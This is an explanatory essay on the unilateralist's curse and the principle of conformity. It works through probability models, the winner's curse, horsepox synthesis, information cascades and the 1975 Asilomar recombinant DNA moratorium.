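# Remedies for the unilateralist's curse: the principle of conformity and its critics

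## Recognising the problem, and what the principle asks

The unilateralist's curse is a problem in ethics and decision theory about groups in which any one member can act for all. If each member acts whenever she personally judges the action good, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, and the group takes harmful actions too often. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) named the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* and proposed a principle of conformity to correct it.

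Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the journal version, opens with a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne variant of HIV while working on a vaccine. Publishing the discovery could help people develop defences, but it could also help someone build a terrible weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. The others' caution achieves nothing, because any one member can reveal the discovery.

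In a unilateralist situation, each member of a group can bring about, or block, something that affects everyone, whatever the others want. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, twenty nations are each able to cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols, and even if nineteen decline, the twentieth could still do it. In another, several newspapers hold the same sensitive document, and the public will read it as soon as one editor decides that the public interest outweighs the risk.

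### The model, with five agents

Suppose the laboratory has five members, and let V be the true value of publishing, counting everyone's interests. Nobody knows V. Each scientist's estimate equals V plus a random error, and the errors are independent. A naive agent is one who acts whenever her own estimate is above zero.

If V is negative, a naive agent publishes only when her error is large enough to lift the estimate past zero, which means larger than −V. Write F for the cumulative distribution of the errors, so that F(x) is the chance that an error falls below x. One agent then holds back with probability F(−V). All N agents hold back with probability F(−V)^N, since their errors are independent, and the chance that at least one of them publishes is

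1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and V is −1, so that publishing does harm equal to one standard deviation of the errors. F(1) is about 0.841, so a lone scientist would publish by mistake 16% of the time. If every scientist is equally accurate, the chance that at least one publishes is 29% with two scientists, almost exactly 50% with four, 58% with the full group of five, and 82% with ten.

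For example, the five estimates might be −2.1, −1.4, −0.9, −0.3 and +0.4. Four scientists correctly expect harm, and the average estimate, −0.86, is close to the true value, but the fifth scientist expects a benefit and publishes.

The chance of publication also depends on how bad, or how good, publishing really is:

| True value V | One naive agent acts | At least one of five acts |
|---|---|---|
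| −2 | 2% | 11% |
| −1 | 16% | 58% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 84% |
| +0.5 | 69% | 99.7% |
| +1 | 84% | 99.99% |

Naive agents are fairly unlikely to take very harmful steps, because only an enormous error would hide the harm. The problem is worst for mildly bad steps, which somebody will nearly always misjudge. As the lower rows show, having five people who can act is an advantage when the step is good. A lone scientist would pass up a step worth +1 about one time in six, while a group of five almost never would. Any remedy that makes people slower to act loses some of this advantage.

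As the number of agents grows, the chance that at least one takes a mistaken step approaches certainty. Bostrom and colleagues note one exception in the working paper. If agents' errors in judging the step's value have an upper limit, and the step's harm exceeds that limit, no agent will misjudge it badly enough to take it, so adding agents adds no risk.

All of this, including the 58% figure, applies to naive agents. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* uses the same vaccine case to argue that fully rational scientists would not simply follow their own impressions, because each would consider what the others' silence implies.

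### The winner's curse, and why good intentions do not help

Auction theorists had already studied a problem with the same structure, called the winner's curse. Several bidders estimate what an object is worth, and the one with the highest estimate wins. If the estimates are right on average, the highest is probably too high, so the winner tends to overpay, and more so as the number of bidders rises. The two problems differ because a bidder wants to benefit herself, whereas the scientist wants publication to be good for everyone.

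People do fall for this trap in experiments. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reproduces results that Holt and Sherman published in 1994, from a simple market in which the seller knows what an object is worth and the buyer must make an offer without knowing. Sellers accept more readily when the object is worth little, so an accepted offer is bad news for the buyer. Buyers who allowed for this should have offered about 3.00, but they offered 3.78 on average. In a version of the market without the trap, they offered 2.03, against a prediction of about 2.00, so general eagerness to buy does not explain the overbidding. These were two-party trades for private gain, quite unlike the case of a laboratory secret, but they suggest that the naive agent is a reasonable description of ordinary people.

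Every agent in the model wants the common good, and they disagree only about what serves it. Self-interest can also produce bad steps, either because what benefits the agent harms others or because she overestimates the benefit to herself, but Bostrom and colleagues treat those as separate problems.

The curse does not require any individual to be biased. In the model, each scientist is as likely to underestimate the value of a step as to overestimate it. The bias appears only in the group's decision, because that depends on the highest estimate. With five agents and standard normal errors, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by about 1.16 on average, which is why the group takes a step worth −1 more often than not. As the group grows, its average estimate tends to become more accurate, but its highest estimate tends to move further from the truth. Bostrom and colleagues contrast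 the curse with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result that larger groups get closer to the truth when they decide together.

### What the principle of conformity requires

Bostrom and colleagues apply the principle to anyone "acting out of concern for the common good in a unilateralist situation". Such a person should become less likely to take the step alone, or to block it alone, and the reduction should be one that *ex ante* can be expected to "lift the curse".

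A policy lifts the curse if everyone following it would remove the surplus of initiatives that the curse would otherwise produce (or the shortage, where people are blocking initiatives). The standard applies to a rule for everyone in such situations, so one person's restraint on one occasion cannot meet it. Total abstention also fails the standard, because if all five scientists resolved never to publish anything risky, they would replace the surplus with a shortage.

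"Ex ante" means judged beforehand, when nobody yet knows the true value of the step or which member has overestimated it. A good or bad result therefore does not show whether someone followed the principle.

The five-agent case illustrates the size of the reduction. If one ordinary member decided for the whole group, she would publish 16% of the time at V = −1. For five people acting separately to match that overall chance of publication, each would have to cut her own chance of publishing from 16% to about 3.4%. Nobody in the laboratory knows V, so nobody can aim at that number directly. The principle sets a target, and the three remedies that Bostrom and colleagues propose (collective deliberation, Bayesian adjustment and moral deference) are different ways of getting near it.

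The principle covers spoiling an initiative, which means preventing it alone by veto or by refusing to take part, as well as acting. When a treaty needs every signatory to ratify it, the most pessimistic government decides whether it takes effect, so the group blocks treaties too often.

### How to tell whether the curse applies

The first question is whether other people can take the same step, and how many. *The Unilateralist's Curse, An Explanation*, an introductory post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists this as the first condition, and a commenter there suggests asking how many others could act but have not. Someone who holds a secret may be unable to ask around, but she can still estimate how likely it is that others have reached the same point and kept quiet.

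A dispute about the foundation Open Philanthropy shows why it matters how many people could take the same action. The foundation gave $30 million to the AI company OpenAI and obtained a seat on its board. Critics within effective altruism, the movement to which the foundation belonged, saw hypocrisy, because ordinary members were warned about the unilateralist's curse while the leadership made a huge bet on its own judgement. A defender replied with a thought experiment about a button that would make all mosquitoes disappear. If a thousand thoughtful people each have the button and nobody has pressed it, anyone tempted to press it should wonder what reason the other 999 have seen not to. If only one person has a button, she can't learn anything from others' inaction and can go by her own best estimate. Dustin Moskovitz, the foundation's main funder, was at the time perhaps the only billionaire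 who approached philanthropy in this way, so hardly anyone else had the option. By contrast, many people could start an advocacy group with inflammatory tactics, so a founder should ask why none of them has.

The reply seems right about the curse, though that depends on who is counted. Other rich donors could have offered OpenAI money, but if they never considered buying influence over the company, they did not decide against it and should not be counted in N. The reply is also not a full defence of the grant. A sole holder of an option still makes ordinary mistakes, 16% of the time in the example above, and with stakes that large there are other reasons to consult people.

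The principle is meant for people who aim at the common good, but the motives of the others who could act also matter. A rival company that could have taken the step may have held back because it saw no profit, in which case an altruist can learn little from its restraint about whether the step is good.

Independence is harder to check. Suppose half the variance in each scientist's error comes from a source they all share, such as the same flawed risk assessment. The chance that at least one of the five publishes at V = −1 then drops from 58% to about 41%. If they share the whole error, it drops to 16%, because all five make the same judgement. Shared sources also make a majority view weaker evidence. A comment on *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* gives the example of a population in which 90% take their view on a topic from a single guru. Agreeing with them looks like siding with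 the majority, but they are all relying on one person's judgement.

The results differ when the whole group shares a bias. If all five scientists overrate publication by 1, a step worth −1 looks neutral on average, so even a lone decider takes it half the time, and a majority vote is no better than a coin toss. If all five underrate it by 1, a step worth +1 looks neutral, so a lone decider misses it half the time, while at least one of five people acting separately takes it 97% of the time. In this second case, the curse offsets the group's bias. Bostrom and colleagues allow for such cases but suspect that they are rare.

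The problem is worse when no one can undo the step. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia. Many others could have done the same, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Reversible steps cause a milder version of the problem. People waste effort on undoing them, may notice the damage late, and can end up with one side repeatedly redoing what the other undoes.

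### A disputed case: horsepox

In January 2018 a team including the virologists Ryan Noyce and David Evans of the University of Alberta published how they had made horsepox virus in the laboratory. Horsepox does not cause disease in people, but it is related to the smallpox virus, and the same methods could help someone recreate smallpox. A month later, in *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) asked whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist out of a hundred pursues work that should be left alone.

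Parts of the test fit well. Nobody can take back a published method. Other people could probably have done the work, although Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, stress that it takes advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few have. Some people who could act in such cases but choose not to may leave no trace. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, mention stories from an earlier controversy over mousepox of researchers who threw out their virus stocks after an alarming result. The journals were in a similar position to the scientists, since the paper needed only one acceptance to be published. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), two leading journals rejected it before PLOS One accepted it. Journals reject papers for many reasons, so this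 does not show that the editors thought it dangerous.

Other parts fit less well, starting with the motives, which were mixed. KPBS (2018) traced the project to Seth Lederman, a pharmaceutical executive who hoped for a safer smallpox vaccine, and Noyce and Evans list commercial freedom to operate among the advantages of synthesising the virus. They also did not act in isolation. They informed the World Health Organization of their research interests, obtained the approvals their institution required, commissioned a legal review and had four Canadian federal agencies evaluate the paper.

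Above all, people still disagree about whether V is positive or negative. Inglesby (2018) argues in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* that the benefits do not justify the risks. Noyce and Evans point to the vaccine and to the promise of such methods against cancer and malaria, and they doubt that capable scientists needed their paper as a blueprint. If they are right, the work was not harmful and so the curse did no damage here, even if the field is vulnerable to it.

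Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, leaves open whether the benefits outweigh the risks, but objects that scientists get their peers' advice too late to change the experiment. They keep their plans to themselves for fear that a competitor will get there first. Esvelt argues that other experts could have proposed safer ways to get the same benefits if they had known about the horsepox plan, such as testing horsepox as a vaccine without publishing where the virus came from.

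## Sharing information and correcting your own estimate

Esvelt complains that scientists hear from their peers too late. The simplest remedy is collective deliberation, in which the people who could take an action share their evidence and reasoning before any of them decides whether to take it.

### Pooling what the group knows

In the laboratory model, the five scientists need to share only their estimates of V. Because their errors are independent and equally large, the average of the five estimates contains everything the group knows about V. If they publish only when the average is above zero, a step worth −1 goes ahead 1.3% of the time, compared with 58% for naive agents. A step worth +1 still goes ahead 98.7% of the time. Sandberg (2012) points out in *Unilateralist*, a mailing-list message, that there is no more data to process, so no other rule does better in the model.

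In practice, estimates differ in accuracy and often draw on the same sources, so people need to share their reasons as well as their conclusions. A discussion might reveal that three of the five scientists rely on the same risk assessment, or that the optimist has run an experiment the others have not heard of.

Once everyone has the same information and interprets it the same way, it hardly matters who has the power to act. Timothy Feddersen, who helped develop the theory of how jurors vote, argues in Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* that the voting rule stops mattering if jurors talk before they vote, because nobody has private information left. This assumes that people say what they know. In the experiment in *Group size and common value public goods*, members of larger groups misreported somewhat more often. Communication still made the groups' choices more efficient, and larger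 groups gained more from it.

Bostrom and colleagues identify several situations in which deliberation fails. Talking takes time and money, and people who could all take the same step may not know of one another. Sometimes the disputed step is telling others. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. He assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, but he could not ask them about the danger without spreading the idea, and at first he vowed to tell no one. After war broke out, he judged that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

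People can also go on disagreeing after a full discussion. The two sides in the horsepox dispute had largely the same published facts but still disagreed about whether the work was worth its risks.

### Why rational people might still disagree

A theorem seems to rule out such lasting disagreements. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. A prior is the probability someone assigns before seeing any evidence, and a posterior is the probability she assigns afterwards. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end.

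Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin of unknown bias. Two people begin by treating every possible bias as equally likely, and each makes one private toss. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

If neither knows how many tosses the other has made, a reported figure does not show how much evidence lies behind it. Someone who saw three heads and one tail would also report 2/3, so each person may give her own tosses more weight. The theorem implies that if they keep announcing their revised figures, they will eventually agree. They could agree in one step by telling each other the results of their tosses, which is a good reason to share evidence directly.

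Aumann's theorem requires the two people's probabilities to be common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. In his example, one person's probability is 1/2 and the other's is 1/3. Each knows the other's figure, but they can go on disagreeing because the second is unsure whether the first knows hers.

The more serious difficulty is the assumption of a common prior. Aumann cites the economist John Harsanyi, who held that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. If so, every disagreement comes from a difference in information or from a mistake. Aumann observes that people who respect one another's opinions still strongly disagree, but he does not treat this as conclusive evidence against Harsanyi's view, since each may suspect the other of a systematic bias. If people's priors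 differ, exchanging opinions need not bring them to agree. Suppose one scientist has always thought that very few groups would want a biological weapon, and another has always thought that many would. They could share every document in the laboratory and still disagree about whether to publish. The theorem also concerns only probabilities, so it does not settle how much weight to give a small chance of catastrophe against a likely medical benefit.

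### Correcting an estimate without talking

An agent who cannot consult anyone can still correct her own estimate of an action's value. Her choice to act makes a difference only if no one else acts, which suggests that the others' estimates were lower than hers, and she adjusts her own to account for this. Bostrom and colleagues call this form of Bayesian adjustment the meta-rationality model.

Suppose that, before anyone studied the question, values of V followed a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the same spread as the errors. The scientist whose estimate was +0.4 should then give her prior and her evidence equal weight, so on her own evidence she expects publication to be worth +0.2.

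Her choice matters only in the decisive case, where the other four all hold back, so she should estimate V on the assumption that she is in that case. If her colleagues are naive, their holding back means that all four of their estimates are below zero. Given this, she now expects publication to be worth about −0.70, so she should stay silent. If she had seen all five estimates, her figure would have been −0.72, so in this instance the adjustment does nearly as well as a full discussion.

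Her colleagues may be making the same adjustment, however. A colleague who holds back might then have a mildly positive estimate, so silence is weaker evidence of harm. The group needs an action threshold T that remains right when everyone uses it. At that threshold, an agent whose estimate is exactly T, and who assumes that all the others are below T, expects the step to be worth exactly zero:

E[V | own estimate = T, all other estimates below T] = 0.

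Bostrom and colleagues find that T is 0.54 for two agents and about 1 for four. The same calculation gives about 1.13 for five. If her four colleagues all use 1.13, the scientist with the +0.4 estimate should revise it to about −0.23 in the decisive case, so she still holds back.

With this threshold, a group of five publishes a step worth −1 about 8% of the time and a step worth +1 about 95% of the time. One member deciding for everyone would publish them 16% and 84% of the time, so the group now does better in both cases, even though its members don't communicate.

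To calculate T, an agent must know how many others could act, how the values of such actions are distributed, how large the errors in estimating those values are, and whether the errors are independent. She must also know that the others are using the same rule.

A rough idea of the number of agents is often enough, since doubling the group from five to ten raises the threshold only from 1.13 to about 1.5. A mistake about how the others behave can matter much more. If the other four are naive, the fifth should act only if her estimate is above about 3.3, because each naive colleague who holds back has an estimate below zero. If the others never considered acting, her threshold is zero.

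Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually carry out the full calculation, because human minds have limited computing power and the value of a real action can seldom be expressed as a single number. An agent can still approximate the calculation by asking whether she would favour publication if she learned that four equally capable colleagues had each considered it and decided against it.

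### Whether the rule is stable

Armstrong (2012) showed in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* that, in the simplest setting, agents who agree on a cautious rule have no reason to break it. The agents in the proof want the same outcomes, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence and cannot communicate. The best strategy they can all share is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can improve the expected result by changing her own strategy while the others keep to theirs.

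The proof relies on the agents being interchangeable. Suppose one agent could improve the expected result by departing from the shared strategy in some direction. The same departure would help equally whichever agent made it, so the group would also do better if every agent moved slightly in that direction. The original strategy would then not be the best one to share.

Following one's own judgement, by contrast, is generally not an equilibrium. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* shows this by adapting a model of jury voting that Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published in 1998. In this version, publishing a paper is either good or bad, with equal prior probability, and each scientist receives an independent private signal that is either favourable or unfavourable.

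Suppose there are 15 scientists and each signal is right 75% of the time. If the others are naive, a scientist with a favourable signal is decisive only when the other 14 all have unfavourable ones. In that case the paper has less than a one in a million chance of being good, so she should not write it.

In the post's solution, each scientist with a favourable signal writes the paper with some probability, and those with unfavourable signals never do. If everyone always stayed silent instead, silence would reveal nothing about their signals, so a scientist with a favourable signal should trust it and write the paper.

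With 15 scientists, that probability is about 15%. A favourable signal is three times as likely if the paper is good as if it is bad. When the other 14 all use the 15% rule, their joint silence is three times as likely if the paper is bad as if it is good. These cancel out, so the decisive scientist thinks the paper is equally likely to be good or bad and has no preference between writing and staying silent.

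The following table compares this rule with some alternatives for the same 15 people.

| Rule | Harmful paper appears | Good paper fails to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is naive | 99% | almost never |
| Each writes 15% of the time on a favourable signal | 43% | 18% |
| One scientist, chosen in advance, decides alone | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | under 2% | under 2% |

Rational caution cuts the risk of a harmful paper by more than half, to 43%, which is still a poor result. Averaged over good and bad papers, the group is wrong 30% of the time, while a single scientist deciding for everyone would be wrong 25% of the time. Armstrong anticipated this possibility and noted that agents might do better if they could take different roles. In the earlier five-agent model, agents using thresholds did better than a lone decider because they could act on strong evidence and ignore weak evidence.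 Here every favourable signal is equally strong, so the scientists can limit how often they act on one only by choosing at random.

Adding more scientists hardly lowers the chance that a harmful paper appears, which stays near 42% unless their signals or standards change. If each scientist published only when at least 70% sure that a paper was good, that chance would fall to about 12% in very large groups, but the group would fail to publish about 69% of good papers.

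Armstrong also proved that this kind of equilibrium is weak. As long as the other 14 scientists follow the 15% rule, one scientist can write whenever she has a favourable signal without making the expected result worse. If all 15 did this, they would be naive agents again. The rule therefore depends on people following it even though each would lose nothing by being the only one to ignore it.

### Whether people make the correction

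The available evidence comes from juries and auctions, which share the logic of the decisive case but do not test the principle of conformity. The jury experiments come closest because jurors want the same result. When conviction requires a unanimous vote, any juror can block it alone, so her vote matters only if everyone else votes to convict. A juror whose own evidence points to innocence should therefore sometimes vote to convict anyway. With 15 jurors and evidence that is 75% accurate, she should block a conviction only about 15% of the time, which is the laboratory example in reverse.

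Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested this theory with laboratory groups of three or six people. They compared unanimity with majority rule, with and without deliberation before the vote. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* notes that individuals did respond to the unusual incentives that unanimity creates. However, the laboratory juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted.

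Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both results with a model in which people make errors. Under unanimity, one mistaken vote to acquit is enough to prevent a conviction, so random errors make it less likely that an innocent defendant is convicted. With a laboratory secret, errors would make release more likely, because one mistaken decision to publish is enough. People who understand the logic but apply it unreliably would probably publish more often than the 43% in the example.

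*Hypothetical Expected Utility* (2021) discusses an experiment in which people voted alongside computers, whose votes determined whether the human vote would be decisive. The subjects did not consider what being decisive implied.

Oil companies did much better. *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions* (Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter, 2003) examines 1,260 offshore tracts that received bids in United States government auctions between 1954 and 1970. Firms could commission seismic surveys but could not drill before bidding, so they often reached very different views of the same tract. The paper estimates what each tract turned out to be worth from production records up to 1991, and compares this with the bids of the 12 largest firms and consortia.

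They measured the winner's curse as the average value of all tracts on which firms bid a given amount, minus the average value of the tracts they won at that amount. It came to $2.73 million, in 1982 dollars, on tracts with at most six potential large bidders, and $6.13 million on tracts with more. Most large firms seem to have allowed for it. On the more competitive tracts, they typically bid about a third of the average value of the tracts they won. The data ruled out a model in which firms ignored that winning was bad news about a tract's value. But firms did overestimate the value of the less competitive tracts when they bid high, and Texaco failed to anticipate the curse at all.

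These firms had expert staff, large sums at stake and years of repeated auctions to learn from, whereas a scientist deciding whether to release a dangerous finding may face the choice only once. Even experience does not always carry over to a new setting. *Cursed Rationalizability* cites a study in which construction managers who bid for contracts in their work did no better than students in a laboratory auction.

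In the Holt and Sherman experiment, the company was always worth 50% more to the buyer than to the seller, and a simulated seller accepted any offer that at least matched the company's value to the seller. The best offer was 3.00, and a buyer who ignored the link between acceptance and value would have offered 3.56. Buyers offered 3.78. Holt and Sherman also ran a version in which the same mistake should make people offer too little, because they fail to see that a higher offer would bring in the more valuable companies. The best offer there was 1.00, and a buyer who missed the link would offer 0.81. Real buyers offered 0.74 on average. The error changed direction as predicted, which suggests that buyers were missing the link. Neither general optimism nor general caution can explain both results.

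*Cursed Rationalizability* also describes an experiment by Gary Charness and Dan Levin that replaced the seller with a card for the bidder to turn over. People still overbid, although there was no other person to misread. Most of the overbidding disappeared when the experimenters presented a simplified version as an explicit choice between lotteries, so that people no longer had to work out what would follow in each case. This is some reason to think that a scientist would judge better if she wrote down the case in which her choice is decisive, where the other four hold back, and estimated the value of publishing in that case alone.

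## Leaving the decision to others

Many people cannot work out what the decisive case implies, and some groups still disagree after sharing everything they know. Bostrom and colleagues propose moral deference for such people and groups, with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Each person keeps her own opinion of the step but lets the group, an institution or a chosen person decide whether to take it.

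The scientist whose estimate was +0.4 can still believe that publication would do good. She only has to know the rule and follow it, which doesn't require a prior, an estimate of the size of her colleagues' errors or a theory of how they reason. Her dissent also remains useful to the others, because the group would have less independent judgement to draw on next time if everyone adopted the prevailing opinion.

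### One person decides

Any rule that replaces five separate decisions with one removes the group's excess of initiatives. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with an arbitrary rule, under which the tallest person able to take the step follows her own estimate and everyone else abstains. If publishing is worth −1, five scientists using this rule publish 16% of the time, just as a lone scientist would. A matching rule for vetoes would let only the tallest member block the step.

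The rule ignores four of the five estimates, and it gives no protection if the tallest scientist is biased or careless. Bostrom and colleagues also doubt that many people would accept it. A group could instead let the member with the best judgement decide. If her errors were half the usual size, she would publish a step worth −1 about 2% of the time, which is slightly better than a majority vote of five ordinary scientists. But the members would have to know of one another and agree on who she is. If two ordinary scientists each believe they are the decider, the chance of a mistaken publication rises to 29%.

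### Existing laws and customs

Bostrom and colleagues' next norm is to defer to existing laws and customs, provided that the curse would disappear if everyone did so. People already accept many of these laws and customs, so the norm would require little change. Informal customs can also help. In the early 2000s, some people thought that two published studies, on mousepox and on the synthesis of poliovirus, could help makers of biological weapons. A group of scientific journals then agreed to screen papers for easily misused information and to seek outside advice about publishing them. Bostrom and colleagues think this may have helped to lift the curse. The agreement would help less if each journal still made its own final decision, because a paper needs only one acceptance to be published, as with the horsepox paper.

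National laws have the same weakness when a step affects the whole world. If every scientist obeys her own government, the government that has the most favorable view of the step will allow it, so the unilateralist situation arises between nations. Suppose twenty countries each let five scientists decide by majority vote, and all hundred scientists err independently. Each country would wrongly approve a step worth −1 only 3% of the time, but there is about a 47% chance that at least one of the twenty would approve it.

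### Holding a vote

If no suitable institution exists, people can set up a new procedure. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that anyone in a unilateralist situation should press for a majority vote among those able to take the step, accept the result and encourage others to accept it. In the laboratory example, the scientists would vote four to one against publishing.

A majority vote in effect follows the middle estimate, so one wild misjudgement cannot decide the outcome. It also reduces bias if people's biases are at least partly independent. Bostrom and colleagues cite work showing that voters need to be right more than half the time only on average, not individually, and that some correlation between their votes does no harm.

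One weakness of voting is that it does not reflect how much harm or benefit each person expects. If three scientists estimate the value of publication at +0.1, +0.1 and +0.2, and two others estimate it at −3, the majority favours publishing although the average estimate is −1.12. A group that can talk should therefore compare estimates and reasons before voting.

Someone who consults others before acting has to count supporters as well as opponents, as a vote does. Suppose she resolves to stop if she can find three opponents. If a step is worth +1 and a hundred people judge it, about sixteen will oppose it by mistake, so she will almost certainly find three and wrongly stop.

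### The recombinant DNA moratorium

By 1973 molecular biologists could join DNA from different species, and the enzyme that made this easy had spread quickly between laboratories. Some of them feared that a common gut bacterium might acquire genes from a tumour virus, or resistance to antibiotics, and infect people. A single laboratory could have created such an organism, whatever the others thought of the risk.

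*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how the field dealt with this. In June 1973 scientists at a research conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards. The Academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already postponed one of his own experiments after another scientist objected. In July 1974 Berg's small committee asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment until the risks were better understood. One kind would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA from other viruses or to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that can move between bacteria.

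Many scientists protested the moratorium, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who led the work on gene splicing and had the most to lose from a pause, signed the committee's letter, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025).

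About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. On the last night the organisers drafted a statement under which most work could resume with safeguards while some experiments would still have to wait. The participants argued over it the next morning, and Berg then asked for a show of hands. Four or five people voted against it, including James Watson, who had helped to launch the moratorium, and Cohen, who protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording. The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of this research, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories, and the rules applied equally to the scientists who had voted against it.

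Bostrom and colleagues present the episode as a procedure developed by consensus. That is broadly fair, although a handful of scientists started the moratorium without polling the field, and the final agreement was not unanimous. The circumstances were also unusually favourable. The committee asked only for a temporary pause on named experiments, and the field's leading members met regularly. Once the NIH issued guidelines in 1976, it could withhold money from anyone who ignored them.

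Within a few years, experience suggested that the dangers were minimal, and the NIH relaxed the rules. The moratorium may therefore have delayed useful work for some months. Under the principle of conformity, this does not make it a mistake, because a policy's merit depends on what people could know beforehand. Fredrickson likewise insists that nobody should judge the conference by the later absence of accidents.

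### Imagining the vote

Someone with a dangerous secret may be unable to organise a vote. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that she act only if she expects that a majority of those able to act would vote in favour. If everyone predicts the others' views accurately, this works as well as a real vote.

However, a scientist who knows nothing about her colleagues' views has to predict them from her own. Suppose, as before, that steps of this kind are as likely to be good as bad. Her estimate of +0.4 is then some evidence that publication is good, and therefore that her colleagues' estimates are also positive. She should think it about 70% likely that at least two of the other four agree with her, which would make a majority for publication. Any other positive estimate would also lead her to predict a majority. All five scientists would therefore act as naive agents do, and would still publish a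 step worth −1 in 58% of cases.

The imagined vote helps only someone who has separate information about the others. If the scientist learns that two of her colleagues are opposed, she needs both of the remaining two on her side, and the chance of a majority falls from about 70% to about 17%. Knowing that she is usually the optimist in the laboratory would also help her. Bostrom and colleagues similarly say that the norm restrains the most optimistic people if they realise they are unusually optimistic.

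### What other people's inaction shows

As with the mosquito button, other people's inaction is evidence against a step if they considered it independently and decided against it. A comment on *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* cites advice from forecasting researcher Phil Tetlock to be more confident in a conclusion when it is shared by forecasters who do not usually agree. But people often hold back because others have, and then their inaction adds little evidence.

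What economists call an information cascade begins when someone's best choice is to follow what earlier people did, whatever her own evidence suggests. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives the example of a paper submitted to one journal after another. A referee who knows that another journal rejected it will lean towards rejection, and a third referee who knows of two rejections will lean further. One acceptance ends the process, so only a cascade of rejections is possible.

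The decision to publish a dangerous secret has the same structure. Suppose the 15 scientists from the earlier example, whose private evidence is right 75% of the time, decide in turn whether to publish, and each knows that everyone before her stayed silent. Each publishes if she thinks the paper is probably good, stays silent if she thinks it is probably bad, and tosses a coin if the two seem equally likely.

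The first scientist stays silent only if her evidence is unfavourable. If the second stays silent too, her evidence was probably unfavourable as well. The third should then stay silent even if her own evidence is favourable, because the first two silences outweigh it. Later scientists therefore learn nothing about her evidence from her silence, so the fourth and everyone after her are in the same position as the third.

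The fifteenth scientist sees that 14 others held back, but she can learn something only from the first two. If her own evidence is favourable, she should put the chance that the paper is good at about 42%. In the earlier example, where the other 14 each decided only on their own evidence, the chance was less than one in a million.

People may also be waiting to see what others do. Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, study investors whose choices reveal what they privately know. Each has a reason to let the others go first, and the resulting delay is costly. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* why investors with good news can't all follow a simple rule of investing immediately or waiting. If they all invested immediately, any one of them would gain by waiting briefly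 to see how many others did. If they all waited, nobody would learn anything, so any one of them would do better to invest immediately.

Zhang's *The Sound of Silence* (2010) found a harmful example among American patients waiting for kidney transplants. Doctors offer a kidney to one patient after another. Patients took earlier refusals as a sign of poor quality and became more likely to refuse, so usable kidneys went to waste despite a constant shortage.

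A scientist who notices that nobody has published should therefore find out, if she safely can, whether the others considered it and whether they decided before they knew what anyone else had done. Even one frank answer may help a lot, because a cascade rests on so little evidence. A written ballot is also better than a show of hands, because people can't wait to see how others vote.

### Who should have a vote

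Bostrom and colleagues' voting norms give a vote to everyone able to take the action. These people are often easy to identify, but they may be unrepresentative. Suppose ten scientists consider a line of research, and the five who think it harmful never learn the techniques. The other five then vote unanimously to go ahead, although the original ten were evenly split.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise a moral objection. They imagine three people who could take a step that would affect millions. Two of the three favour it, but almost everyone else affected thinks it would do harm. It seems wrong for the two to prevail.

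The same question came up at Asilomar. Science for the People, a campaigning group that included molecular biologists, told the conference in an open letter that scientists should not make such decisions without public participation. The participants never formally discussed the letter. Many of them were also not experts on the danger they were discussing. When Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, asked the members of one panel which of them had experience of handling organisms that could cause epidemics, they sheepishly admitted that they had too little. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, later regretted that there were no ecologists at the conference.

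These complaints suggest two different electorates. Giving a vote to everyone affected answers the moral objection, but most of them may know little about the risks. Accuracy should improve if the vote goes instead to everyone competent to judge, though someone must decide who they are. At Asilomar, for example, Berg had the final say over the invitations.

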